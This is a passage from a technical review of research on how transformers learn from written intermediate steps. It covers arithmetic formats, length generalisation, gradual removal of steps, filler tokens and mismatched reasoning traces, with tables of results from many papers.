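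Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve this task in one pass at every length. A single layer is enough if the model writes out each step, as in the encyclopaedia example. But the model can also earn nearly full reward by moving back and forth along the right chain for any number of steps. The reward depends only on the last point, so it does not favour the direct route.

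What the model learns depends on how many training examples start near the end of a chain. Ran-Milo and colleagues call the share that start within s links of the end the simplicity mass, c. They prove two results:

- **With easy examples:** If c is above zero for some fixed s, then after training time of order n²/(cε²), each step the model writes moves one link forward with probability at least 1 − ε. This holds for every starting point, including ones further from the end than any in training.
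- **Without easy examples:** If every example starts more than some fixed fraction of n links from the end, the model's behaviour stays almost unchanged for a training time that grows exponentially with n.

The first result also requires that no training examples have intermediate difficulty, which the authors think is a by-product of their proof.

The reason lies in what the reward reveals about the early steps. At first, the model sometimes jumps to a random place in either chain, and after such a jump it is equally likely to finish at either end. If h is the probability of at least one jump and S the chance of success without one, the overall chance of success is:

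(1 − h)S + h/2

Suppose the model jumps on 10% of its steps. From 50 links away, it has about a 0.5% chance of arriving without a jump, so its reward is nearly a coin toss and gives almost no information about whether moving forward was right. From two links away, moving forward usually leads to the right end, and the reward reinforces it. The model treats all points alike, so what it learns near the end applies everywhere. As in STaR, the obstacle is lucky answers. More sampling would not remove it, because the proof already assumes that training uses the exact average reward.

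The theorem covers a one-layer transformer without softmax, in which training changes only the attention weights. It also assumes that the model starts with a slight preference for moving forward over moving back. Training therefore amplifies an existing tendency, as Yue and colleagues would expect, but the trained model can follow chains it previously had almost no chance of following.

To test the idea on an ordinary language model, Ran-Milo and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct systems of equations in which some variables depend on others, and rewarded only the final answer and its format. They tested it on problems at difficulty 15:

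| Training problems | Accuracy at difficulty 15 |
|---|---|
| Difficulty 15 only | 52.9% |
| Difficulties 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| Difficulties 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

The model did far better on hard problems when trained only on easier ones than when trained on the hard ones. Easy problems still helped when the number of difficulty levels and the amount of training stayed the same, so variety does not explain the improvement. After training only on hard problems, the model still solved about half of them, though the paper describes this as a complete failure. Training only on very easy problems did not work either.

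The researchers also tried a version in which the relevant variables form a single chain. Although the reward did not depend on a solution's length, another language model judged that 98 of 100 correct solutions from the trained model traced the chain back from the target and then calculated the values in order, without detours.

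## Small transformers trained from scratch: step format and longer problems

The Qwen model that Ran-Milo and colleagues trained on equations had already been pretrained on a lot of mathematical text, so it is hard to tell how much of its skill at using steps came from pretraining. Researchers can avoid this problem by starting from random weights and training only on examples they generate themselves. They also know the algorithm behind each correct step, so they can find exactly where the model first goes wrong. Because the networks are small, researchers can train many of them and change one thing at a time.

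### One sum in four formats

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, trained NanoGPT, a small open version of the GPT design with 10.6 million parameters, to add numbers of up to three digits. The model read and wrote one character at a time. They compared four ways of writing the same sums:

| Format | How it writes 128 + 367 | Examples needed for 100% accuracy | Tokens per example |
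|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 128+367=495 | Never reached | 13 |
| Reversed | 128+367=594 | 2,500 to over 4,000 | 15 |
| Simplified scratchpad | A->5, C->1; A->9, C->0; A->4, C->0; then 495 | 2,000 | 64 |
| Detailed scratchpad | Every column worked out in full, then 495 | 1,000 | 281 |

In the simplified scratchpad, A is the next digit of the answer and C is the carry. The detailed scratchpad first lists and counts the digits of both numbers. It then has one line for each column, showing the digits still to add, the answer so far, the carry and the calculation, such as 8+7+0=15. The figure for the reversed format is a range because the paper gives about 2,500 examples in one place and more than 4,000 in another. With the plain format, accuracy levelled off slightly above 85%, even with 10,000 examples.

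The model needed fewer examples when they were more detailed, but more text in total. Multiplying the last two columns gives 281,000 training tokens for the detailed scratchpad, 128,000 for the simplified one, and roughly 38,000 to 60,000 for reversed digits. With reversed digits, the model also writes only 6 tokens per sum at test time, instead of 258.

Part of the gap between plain and reversed digits may come from the dollar signs added to the reversed examples. Lee and colleagues had found that padding the numbers with zeros helped in both formats, and that putting a dollar sign at each end of the example had the same effect. They used neither aid in the plain examples.

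### Why reversing the digits helps

As with Nye and colleagues' sums, a model that writes the answer in the usual order needs the carries before it has worked through the columns that produce them. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes these carries as running against the direction in which the model writes. If the model starts with the units, each digit of the answer depends only on the two digits in that column and the carry from the previous one.

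The reversed format doesn't include the carry, but the model can compute it from the previous column. If the two input digits in that column add up to more than its answer digit, there was a carry. For example, 8 + 7 is 15, which is more than the 5 in the answer. The digits of a reversed answer therefore also serve as intermediate steps.

Lee and colleagues tested what the model relied on by replacing the first two digits of its answer with random wrong ones and having it write the third. With reversed digits, it was right 81% of the time and never off by more than 1, as one would expect of a model that adds the column correctly but sometimes gets the carry wrong. With the plain format, it was right only 50% of the time.

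The model also learned reversed addition suddenly, going from being unable to add to adding perfectly between 1,000 and 4,000 examples, out of a million possible sums. Lee and colleagues compare this to filling in an addition table, whose entry in row i and column j is i + j. The table is the sum of two matrices, one constant along each row and one constant along each column, so it has rank 2 and a small share of its entries determines the rest. On two-digit sums, the transformer and a standard algorithm for completing such tables both began to succeed at around 1,500 examples.

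But the algorithm can't fill in a row that has no entries, whereas the transformer still got over 99.9% of sums right when 500 of the numbers never appeared in its training data. It did worse when the training data lacked a digit in one place. Without any 5s in the units place, it got only 66% of sums with a 5 there right. It had seen 5s in the tens and hundreds places, so some of what it had learned about adding 5 was tied to the digit's place.

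### Smaller steps on the same problems

Recchia attributed the cases where steps hurt to the steps being too large, but the early studies had not varied step size on a fixed set of word problems. Lee and colleagues ran a similar test on subtraction, comparing two detailed scratchpads. One works column by column from the units and corrects a negative result at the end, so 128 − 367 becomes −300 + 61 = −239. The other first compares the two numbers, swaps them if the second is larger, and adds a minus sign. The model was considerably less accurate with the second method, though people would probably prefer it. Most of the model's errors with this method came from misjudging which number was larger, a single step that can depend on several columns at once.

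Training on intermediate steps also helped little with sines and square roots. The scratchpad for square roots lists rounds of Newton's method, and each round requires a division that may be as hard to compute as the square root itself.

*Shattered Compositionality* (2026) measured how long NanoGPT took to learn to add four numbers. Without steps, it needed about 60,000 training iterations. It needed 10,000 when it first grouped the digits by column. For 811 + 856 + 239 + 313, it wrote the hundreds as 100(8+8+2+3) and did the same for the tens and units. When it also wrote the column totals, 21, 10 and 19, it needed 1,000. Sums this short take little serial computation, so most of the benefit probably comes from the easier training signal.

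### Longer sums than any in training

The column method works for numbers of any length, so a model that had learned it should be able to add longer numbers than it has seen, an ability called length generalisation. But after training on reversed sums with one-digit and three-digit numbers, NanoGPT could add neither two-digit nor four-digit numbers. After training on plain sums of up to seven digits, it could not add eight-digit numbers.

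The detailed scratchpad didn't help with longer numbers. A model trained on up to three digits could add columns but couldn't reliably copy a list of four digits. Asked for 8465 + 3541, it copied the numbers as 846 and 351, wrote that each had three digits, and added them correctly. When Lee and colleagues supplied all the working, so that the model only had to put the carry of 1 in front of the digits 2, 0, 0 and 6, it wrote 1206 instead of 12006.

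Nye and colleagues had found that larger models were more accurate on slightly longer sums. In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested whether size also helped on two other tasks, using pretrained Google models with 244 million to 64 billion parameters. In one task, parity, the model must say whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. In the other, it must follow a short program and report the value of the last variable. They fine-tuned the models on strings of 10 to 21 bits and programs of 3 to 8 lines, then tested them on up to 40 bits and 19 lines. At every model size, accuracy was nearly perfect at the training lengths and fell rapidly beyond them.

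Fine-tuning on a scratchpad that recorded the parity after each bit failed in much the same way. On strings longer than those in training, the model made mistakes even in the early steps, which it got right on shorter strings, so the failure was not just small errors adding up. Anil and colleagues infer that the model's attention was missing the relevant bit. Padding every example so that this bit was always the same distance away helped but did not solve the problem.

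Showing worked examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning, worked on much longer problems. Anil and colleagues retold parity as a story in which people either flip a coin or leave it alone. After seeing a few short examples, a model with 128 billion parameters often worked correctly through stories with twenty people. Each step had a number and a person's name, which probably helped the model keep its place. These labels cannot fully explain the result, because fine-tuning on the same story, without examples in the prompt, lowered accuracy on the longer problems. On the variable task, where the pretrained model was weaker, fine-tuning with examples in the prompt was no better than fine-tuning without them.

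### Multiplication as a graph

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) measured a calculation's difficulty by its structure as well as its length. They drew each calculation as a graph in which every value is a node, with arrows leading to it from the values used to compute it. For 7 × 49, the inputs are 7, 4 and 9. Multiplying 7 × 9 gives 63, which splits into the digit 3 and the carry 6. Adding the carry to 7 × 4 = 28 gives 34, and writing 34 in front of the 3 gives 343.

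The depth of the graph is the length of the longest path from an input, which here is 4, the number of arrows in 9 → 63 → 6 → 34 → 343. Average parallelism is the number of nodes divided by the depth, which is 9/4 for this simple version of the graph. Width is meant to reflect how many values the calculation requires keeping track of at once.

"Faith and Fate" fine-tuned GPT-3, a pretrained model, on about 1.8 million multiplications. The model was nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. When fine-tuned on the steps of long multiplication, it was again nearly perfect within the training range, but it failed completely on problems with deeper or wider computation graphs. Continuing to train long after accuracy had levelled off, at a cost of $40,000 to $50,000 per run, made no difference.

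Dziri and colleagues conclude that the model matches parts of a problem to parts it has seen before, without learning the general method. For each value in the model's working, they searched the training data for the same subgraph, meaning the value and everything that led to it. They found many more matches for problems the model got right than for those it got wrong. However, the paper takes these subgraphs from the model's own working, and a subgraph with a mistake in it cannot match correct training data. Wrong answers would therefore have fewer matches even if the model were using the general method and making occasional mistakes.

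They also found that on four-digit by two-digit multiplications, a size outside the training range, 82.3% of the correct final answers followed working with at least one error. The model must have reached many of these answers by some route other than the steps it wrote.

They also extend the formula pⁿ to allow for recovery. Suppose each step goes wrong with probability ε, and a chain that has gone wrong returns to the correct value with probability at most c. The chance sₙ of being right after n steps then satisfies:

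sₙ ≤ (1 − ε − c)sₙ₋₁ + c

In the long run, this chance is at most c/(c + ε), or about 9% if ε is 1% and c is 0.1%. But a constant ε gives a smooth decline, which does not explain why a model is nearly perfect at the sizes it was trained on and fails completely beyond them. That pattern requires the steps to become less reliable on longer problems, as Anil and colleagues observed.

### Making every step look the same

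In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) varied the number of steps without lengthening the input. Their model receives 24 points joined by arrows into one or two loops, and must determine whether one point leads to another. Its scratchpad follows the arrows from the starting point. For example, if the question is whether a leads to t, and the arrows run from a to x, x to q and q back to a, the model writes a, x, q, a and answers no. After training on problems that took 6 steps, the model failed on problems that took 12, although the input was not any longer.

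Their remedy, the inductive scratchpad, changes what the model can attend to:

1. Special tokens separate the question from the working, and each state of the working from the next.
2. While the model writes a new state, a mask hides every earlier state except the latest one.
3. The program renumbers the positions, so that the latest state always appears to come straight after the question.
4. The model repeats this until it writes a token that ends the working.

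The tenth step then has the same form as the second, and the network only has to learn how to get from one state to the next. With this change, the model trained on 6 steps could handle 12.

Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, took their format from the Turing machine, a theoretical computer that can run any algorithm. It has a tape of symbols and a head that reads one symbol, may replace it, and moves one place left or right. Each state of the tape is therefore a copy of the last with a small change. Their scratchpad for 4324 + 139 works in the same way:

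| Line | What happens |
|---|---|
| 4324+139 | The problem |
| 432e+13j (1,3) | 4 + 9 = 13, so carry 1 and write 3 |
| 43c+1d (0,63) | 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 |
| 4d+b (0,463) | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| e+^ (0,4463) | Only the 4 is left |
| 4463 | The answer |

The letters a to j stand for the digits 0 to 9 and mark the column in use, and the brackets hold the carry and the answer so far. The task is mostly copying, so Hou and colleagues chose a way of handling positions known to help with that. Each layer of a transformer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. In their 150-million-parameter model, some heads attend only to the last few tokens, while the others attend to the whole context but receive no information about position.

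These are the lengths the two methods reached:

| Method and task | Longest in training | Longest reached |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive scratchpad, parity | 30 bits | 50 to 55 bits |
| Inductive scratchpad, addition with random spaces in the input | 10 digits | 18 digits |
| Inductive scratchpad, addition with random tokens in the input | 4 digits | 26 digits |
| Turing program, addition | 50 digits | 100 digits |
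| Turing program, multiplication by a one-digit or three-digit number | 50 digits | 100 digits |
| Turing program, fitting a linear model one data point at a time | 50 points | 80 points |

For Turing programs, accuracy at the longest length was between 95% and 98%. On the last task, Hou and colleagues counted answers within a small rounding error as correct. Abbe and colleagues needed an unnatural input format to reach 26 digits. Their results, like those for Turing programs, varied with the random starting weights.

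The two methods are more alike than their descriptions suggest, because both limit the model to recent working. At test time, Hou and colleagues' model had access to only the latest 500 tokens. A line of working for a 100-digit sum takes roughly 100 to 200 tokens, so this covered only the last few lines. The inductive scratchpad similarly hides all but the latest state.

Hou and colleagues have limited evidence for the universal length generalisation claimed in their paper's title. They trained models to imitate ten randomly generated Turing machines, and the models did almost perfectly on tapes two to three times longer than those in training. However, they tested only one step at a time, and they acknowledge that errors could accumulate over a full run.

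### What later work confirms and overturns

Most later studies confirm that ordinary steps are not enough for longer problems. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, trained transformers from scratch to write out steps for parity, logical formulas and repeated shuffling, and none could handle longer problems. They attribute the failure to two operations. One is copying text that contains repeated sequences, because a model that finds its place by matching the last few tokens can jump to the wrong copy. The other is finding the latest value of something that has changed several times.

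Their format gives each position in the input its own label, called a signpost token, and reuses these labels in the steps. It also records changes instead of values. If a cell goes from 0 to 1, back to 0, and to 1 again, the record contains two changes to 1 and one change away from 1, so the current value must be 1. The model can compute this by comparing the counts, without identifying the most recent entry. Both techniques improved results on longer problems.

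Models can also stick to the number of steps they saw in training when a problem needs fewer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) describes a model trained to apply a transformation to a string of letters twice. When the prompt called for one application, the model padded its working to the length used for two.

*Turing Machine Imitator is Length Generalizable Reasoner* (2025) reports better length generalisation in large language models fine-tuned on traces that imitate a Turing machine, and finds that the machine-like structure matters more than humanlike thinking. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a model solves Sudoku puzzles in segments, using summaries to keep the text it must read short. Its total reasoning could grow by orders of magnitude while the segments stayed about as long as in training.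 The paper acknowledges that lengthening the reasoning this way is much easier than handling longer inputs, where large gains are still hard to achieve reliably. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) notes that ordinary transformers still struggle with longer binary sums unless labels mark the matching digits.

The strongest evidence that the failures of 2023 can be overcome comes from some of the same researchers. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained a standard transformer with 14 million parameters and no position encoding on 2 million reversed addition problems, using numbers of up to 16 digits. They then had the model solve 50,000 problems with 17-digit numbers and trained it on its own answers together with the original data. They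 repeated this with 18 digits, then 19, and so on. The model eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, although its only training answers for numbers longer than 16 digits were ones it had generated itself.

The model learns from its own output, as in STaR, but without anyone checking the answers. This works only if the model is already nearly always right on sums one digit longer than those it has trained on. For multiplication with written steps, errors built up from round to round until the researchers filtered the answers, either by discarding those of suspicious length or by keeping only those on which several models agreed.

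The method shows that a small standard transformer can represent a procedure that works for 100 digits, and can learn it without being given correct answers to problems longer than 16 digits. It doesn't show that a model can generalize directly from 16 digits to 100, since it trains on every length in between.

Ran-Milo and colleagues also found a case that needed no special format. They trained a small transformer with an outcome reward to follow chains of 12 points, using only problems that took at most four steps. It solved every test problem, including those that took eleven steps. As with Abbe and colleagues' loops, the input was no longer than in training, so the model never had to locate information in a longer text.

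### From small models to large ones

Lee and colleagues' 2023 study also fine-tuned GPT-3 on 1,000 examples in each format. The largest version gave these results:

| Format | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 34.0% | 84.8% |
| Reversed | 80.9% | 66.0% |
| Simplified scratchpad | 88.7% | 15.4% |
| Detailed scratchpad | 99.5% | 99.5% |

For addition, the formats ranked in the same order with GPT-3 as with NanoGPT. For subtraction, reversed digits and the simplified scratchpad lowered GPT-3's accuracy, although reversing had helped NanoGPT. Lee and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 had to unlearn the usual way of writing numbers. A network trained from scratch has nothing to unlearn, so the best format for it may be a poor choice for a pretrained model. The detailed scratchpad worked well for both kinds of model, and raised the addition accuracy of the smallest GPT-3 model tested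 from 0.3% to 99.8%.

A small model's failure is weak evidence about large models, since it may depend on details such as how the model encodes positions. A success is more informative, because it shows that the skill requires neither scale nor pretraining. Small models also let researchers measure length generalisation, because the lengths of the training problems are known. GPT-5 added up very long lists in the experiment by Sinha and colleagues, but outsiders can't tell whether it was extrapolating, because they don't know how long the sums in its training data were.

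Some of these findings also hold for pretrained models. Kraus and colleagues added their signposts and records of changes to prompts for three pretrained models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and these formats improved accuracy too. In 2025, Lee and colleagues repeated their self-training with pretrained Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, which reached longer problems in fewer rounds than models trained from scratch.

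## Training and testing with the steps removed, scrambled or replaced

Comparing formats shows which correct steps a model learns from most easily, but not what the steps contribute. To find that out, researchers delete the steps, replace them with dots or attach them to the wrong problem, and keep the rest of the training as similar as they can. If accuracy does not fall, the task did not require what they removed. A drop is harder to interpret, because the model may have needed the steps only while it was learning.

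### Deleting a few tokens at a time

When Nye and colleagues removed the scratchpad from their addition models all at once, the earlier training on steps brought no significant benefit. Later researchers tried less abrupt methods. In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) trained one model to write out the steps and a second to predict some of the first model's internal vectors directly from the problem. A third model used those predictions to produce the answer. With GPT-2 Medium, the system could multiply two five-digit numbers without writing any steps.

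Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, replaced this with a much simpler procedure that needs only one model. For 12 × 34, the working is 48 + 360, written with the digits reversed as "8 4 + 0 6 3". The model first learns to write the working before the answer, "8 0 4". Training then continues with the first token of the working deleted, then the first two, and so on, until none is left. In practice, they deleted eight more tokens with each pass through the data.

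Each deletion suddenly changes what the model has to predict, which can ruin training. The researchers therefore cleared the optimiser's record of past gradients at every deletion. About 2% of the time they also deleted more tokens than the schedule required, so that the model had some practice at the next stage before that stage began.

They trained GPT-2 Small, with 117 million parameters, on 808,000 problems of each size:

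| Training and testing | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 | 7 × 7 | 9 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Steps deleted gradually, direct answer | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| Steps written out at test time | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The written steps for a nine-digit problem take up 246 tokens, and the model that skips them answers 11 times as fast. GPT-2 Small has only 12 layers, but it can compute many of the partial products in parallel because they do not depend on one another. A model can therefore multiply numbers of these lengths without the extra serial computation, external memory or rounding to tokens that written steps provide. It did need the training signal from the steps, and that benefit remained after the steps were removed, unlike in Nye and colleagues' addition experiment.

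Including easier problems in training can also supply the signal that written steps provide. Deng and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-2 Small learned multiplication of up to 14 digits without steps, from a mixture of shorter and longer problems. Ran-Milo and colleagues found a similar benefit from easy problems when training with rewards.

On GSM8K, the models kept less of the benefit of writing out the steps. GPT-2 Small scored 13% when trained on answers only, 30% when the steps were gradually deleted during training, and 41% when it wrote the steps, so it kept about three-fifths of the gain. Mistral 7B kept a little under half. Phi-3, with 3.8 billion parameters, kept almost none, scoring 28%, 31% and 74% in the same three conditions.

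### Why gradual deletion worked when a single switch did not

The speed of deletion seems to matter a great deal. When Deng and colleagues deleted 16 tokens per pass instead of 8, training on seven-digit multiplication failed. Deleting all the steps at once is the extreme case. The model then has to do all the hidden work with only the answer to learn from. Under gradual deletion, it learns to do a few tokens' worth of that work at a time, and the remaining steps still provide training targets.

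The order of deletion also matters, as starting from the end of the working did much worse than starting from the beginning. Deng and colleagues suspect that the model can spread the computation of early steps across all the input positions, whereas late steps depend on earlier results and leave few positions in which to compute them.

This explanation is plausible but unproven, because nobody tried gradual deletion on Nye and colleagues' sums, and their models also trained for far less time. Gradual deletion is also unreliable. Two runs on nine-digit multiplication differed only in their random seed, and one failed.

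Theory gives some support for removing the steps in stages. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, study a version of parity in which only k of the n bits count. They prove that if training removes the steps in log₂k stages, a transformer can learn to answer without them, using a number of examples that grows only polynomially with n. With 16 relevant bits, that means four stages and a network of four layers. It may be enough for each deletion to add no more than one layer's worth of new work. The number of deleted tokens is probably not the most important factor, since each stage removes a large part of the working.

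### What goes wrong in ordinary training

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) examined what a small network had learned from gradual deletion. They trained two-layer transformers from scratch on 80,800 four-digit multiplications. The network trained with gradual deletion got every test problem right, while networks trained only on answers got about 1% right, whether they had two layers or 12. The 29% in Deng and colleagues' experiment came from a pretrained model given ten times as many examples.

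Number the digits from the right, starting at 0, and call them aᵢ and bⱼ. The total for column k of the product is:

ĉₖ = (sum of aᵢbⱼ over all pairs with i + j = k) + carry from column k − 1

For each column k, ĉₖ is the sum of the column's digit products plus the carry from the column before. Its last digit goes into the answer and the rest carries over. For 12 × 34, the columns give 2 × 4 = 8, then 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, then 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 408. In a four-digit problem, column 3 (counting from 0) adds four products, and the carry into it depends on six more.

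The network trained on answers quickly learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, and later the third from the right. It never learned the four in between. Its errors on those digits kept producing gradients, but the resulting updates did not correct the errors, and the network did no better after 60 passes through the data than after 13. Changing an input digit often had little effect on the middle digits of its answer, which shows that it was not using all the products it needed.

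In the successful network, each attention head in the first layer attends, at a given position, to one digit from each number and stores information about their product there. The second layer then collects the products that belong to the current column. The positions of the problem and of the answer digits already written serve as a hidden scratchpad. Bai and colleagues could also compute ĉₖ fairly accurately from the network's internal vectors with a linear formula, but this worked much less well on the failed network.

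They then trained a new network of the same size without any written steps, but with an extra penalty whenever such a formula failed to recover ĉₖ from two of the second layer's attention heads. It reached 99%, so two layers were always enough, and ordinary training didn't find the weights. Bai and colleagues present this as learning without a chain of thought, which is true in the sense that the network saw no written steps. But ĉₖ is an intermediate result that someone who knows the algorithm has to supply, so the experiment replaces one training signal about the steps with another.

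*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes the diagnosis. It argues that related digits are far apart because people write the problem as a single line. On a two-dimensional grid of digit products, each operation involves only neighbours, and a model with 321 parameters is enough. This is a good argument for a different design if the goal is to multiply. It explains less about language models, which have to read problems as lines of text. The grid also already pairs the digits, which Bai and colleagues' failed network could not learn to do.

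### Keeping the results and dropping the words

*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) kept the steps at test time but deleted every token that was neither a number nor a symbol, which had little effect on accuracy. The researchers then replaced written numbers with special tokens that each held a complete number. This did better than the ordinary steps on five-digit multiplication. It did worse on dynamic programming problems, where the model fills in a table from earlier entries and the special tokens had to hold larger numbers.

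These results favour the external-memory explanation, since the sentences around the partial results contribute little, at least on problems that consist entirely of calculation.

### Dots in place of steps

Replacing the intermediate steps with filler tokens, such as a row of dots, keeps the extra tokens but removes their content. The dots give the network more positions at which to compute and store vectors, but they do not lengthen the chain of computation, because they record no results.

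Wei and colleagues found that dots did not help the models they prompted. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, looked for a task where dots would help. In their main task, 3SUM, the model takes a list of short digit strings and outputs whether any three of them have digits that sum to a multiple of 10 in every position. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10.

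One way to write the steps is to list the sum of every pair. No sum depends on another, so a network could compute each one at a separate dot, search in the next layer for a third string that completes it, and check at the final token whether any dot found a match.

Pfau and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters from scratch on 10 million examples, half with the pair sums written out and half with dots instead. On lists of 12 three-digit strings, it got 100% right when given dots. A model trained to answer immediately got 66%, close to guessing, after five times as many passes through the data. On lists of six, both kinds of model could learn the task.

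The researchers tested whether the dots contributed to the computation by freezing most of a trained network and refitting its last attention layer to use fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98% when the layer used 60% of them.

Whether the dots helped depended on the training data. Models trained on dots alone, without any written pair sums, stayed at about 71% on lists of 14, no better than with immediate answers. Pfau and colleagues also trained models on written steps that add up one digit place at a time and continue only with the triples that still qualify. Each of these steps depends on earlier results, as in most human reasoning, and the models did not learn to use the dots.

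Dots therefore help by giving the model more parallel computation and storage, which is closer to the memory explanation than to the serial computation one. To use them, the model also needs a training signal that shows how to divide the work. Ordinary text seldom provides one, which may be why the early language models gained nothing from dots.

Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Think before you speak*, had tried to teach the skill through general pretraining. They inserted special pause tokens at random places in 200 billion tokens of web text, so that pauses made up 10% of each sequence, and did not train the model to predict them. In fine-tuning and testing, they put 10 or 50 pauses between the question and the answer. A 1-billion-parameter model improved on eight of nine tasks. It gained 18 points on SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase from a given passage, but only 1 point on GSM8K,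 from 7.5% to 8.5%. Adding pauses only at fine-tuning gave smaller and less consistent gains, and lowered the GSM8K score.

Cobbe and colleagues gained 15 points on GSM8K from written solutions, though they used a larger model and a calculator. Extra positions seem to help most when the model has to find something in a text and least when it has to work something out in stages.

### Large models that use filler without training for it

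In late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt reported in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* that some large models had learned on their own to benefit from filler text. He made models answer mathematics problems immediately, but in some prompts he first added a line counting from 1 to 300 or repeated the problem several times. On 907 fairly easy competition problems, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45% without filler and 51% with it. Dots, meaningless Latin text and repeating the problem five times all worked about as well as counting.

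A difference this large between paired answers would almost never arise by chance, but the gain is small. The same model solved 90.6% of these problems when it could reason in writing, so filler provided about an eighth of the gain from written steps.

Filler does not always help. GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 showed no clear gain from it. On generated arithmetic, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 53% to 68% when the prompt repeated the problem ten times, but fell to 32% when the prompt counted to 100 instead.

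Filler barely changed DeepSeek V3's accuracy on Greenblatt's arithmetic, but *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found tasks on which it helped the model a great deal. In one, the model had to solve a short chain of equations, such as ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and then find 3da − 79. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on this task from 31% to 61%, and that of Kimi K2, another open model, from 18% to 36%.

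Because these models are open, Brauer and colleagues could examine their internal vectors. They converted the vectors at each dot into their highest-scoring tokens and found the intermediate values of the problem there. To test whether the model used these values, they had it add a number to a remembered fact, such as the age at which Mozart died, and replaced the vectors at the dots with those from a problem about a different fact. With 100 dots, the model gave the other problem's answer 13% of the time. Many of its other answers changed too, but didn't match that answer exactly.

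They also compared dots with written steps on the equations. When the model wrote its steps, each value appeared in its vectors just before the model wrote it down. With dots, earlier values appeared in lower layers and later values in higher layers, as they did when the model answered immediately. As the transformer's design would suggest, the dots spread a single pass over more positions but did not turn it into a longer chain.

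### Steps from the wrong problem

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) kept the form of the steps but broke their connection to the problem. The researchers trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The steps were traces of A*, a standard search algorithm that always explores the cell with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance left. Each line of the trace names a cell, gives these two distances, and records whether the algorithm has just discovered the cell or finished with it.

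For the swapped condition, they shuffled the traces among the 500,000 training mazes. Every maze kept its correct path, but the trace before it described the search of some other maze. They later fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, on 50,000 mazes in the same three ways, with the traces in plain English. The table gives the share of correct paths on mazes of the kind used in training, and on a kind with longer corridors:

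| Training data | From scratch, familiar | From scratch, long corridors | Qwen3-8B, familiar | Qwen3-8B, long corridors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Correct traces | 79.9% | 54.0% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Swapped traces | 83.3% | 52.6% | 98.0% | 76.6% |

In the models trained from scratch, irrelevant traces helped as much as correct ones, and on cave-like mazes with loops they helped more. A model trained on such mazes with swapped traces solved 89.1% of new mazes, compared with 56.2% for a model trained with correct traces. A second pair of runs gave a similar gap.

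A model trained on correct traces could still reach a right answer after an invalid trace. On the cave-like mazes, 81% of the correct paths followed a trace that obeyed the rules of A*. Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward then raised accuracy from 56% to 89%, but the share of valid traces among the correct answers fell to 43%.

Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the usefulness of the steps does not come from their meaning. The evidence is strong for these mazes, but it does not show how the swapped traces help. They may act as filler, giving the network thousands of extra positions. They may also teach it something general, because a trace of any maze shows which cells are neighbours and how far apart they are. A training run with dots of the same length in place of the traces would help to separate these two possibilities. Models trained on swapped traces may also have done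 better partly because those trained on correct traces made errors when writing their own. About a third of the traces those models produced across all the test mazes were malformed, and such an error does more harm to a model that relies on its trace.

The Qwen3-8B results support the paper's conclusion less than the researchers suggest. They call these results largely consistent with the rest because the model did much better after training on swapped traces than before fine-tuning. But training on paths alone worked at least as well as training on swapped traces for nearly every kind of maze, whereas correct traces raised accuracy on long corridors from 78% to 99%.

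Mazes also differ from most reasoning problems in that the answer is itself a long series of moves, and the model can use each move to work out the next. Even a model that ignores its trace therefore performs a long serial computation as it writes the path. It can't do this when answering a word problem whose answer is one number.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) repeats the swap on school mathematics problems whose steps a program can check. The model trained on swapped traces fell sharply behind models trained on correct traces as the number of operations grew. The serial-computation and memory explanations both predict this result.

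Experiments on long reasoning in ordinary prose gave similar results. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on long solutions that they had altered. Changing the content within steps harmed accuracy much less than deleting, inserting or shuffling whole steps. As they deleted more steps, accuracy fell back to its level before fine-tuning. When they inserted steps from elsewhere, so that the steps no longer followed from one another, the model wrote longer answers with more of the phrases typical of reasoning, but its accuracy fell to that level or below.

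## What a transformer cannot compute in one pass

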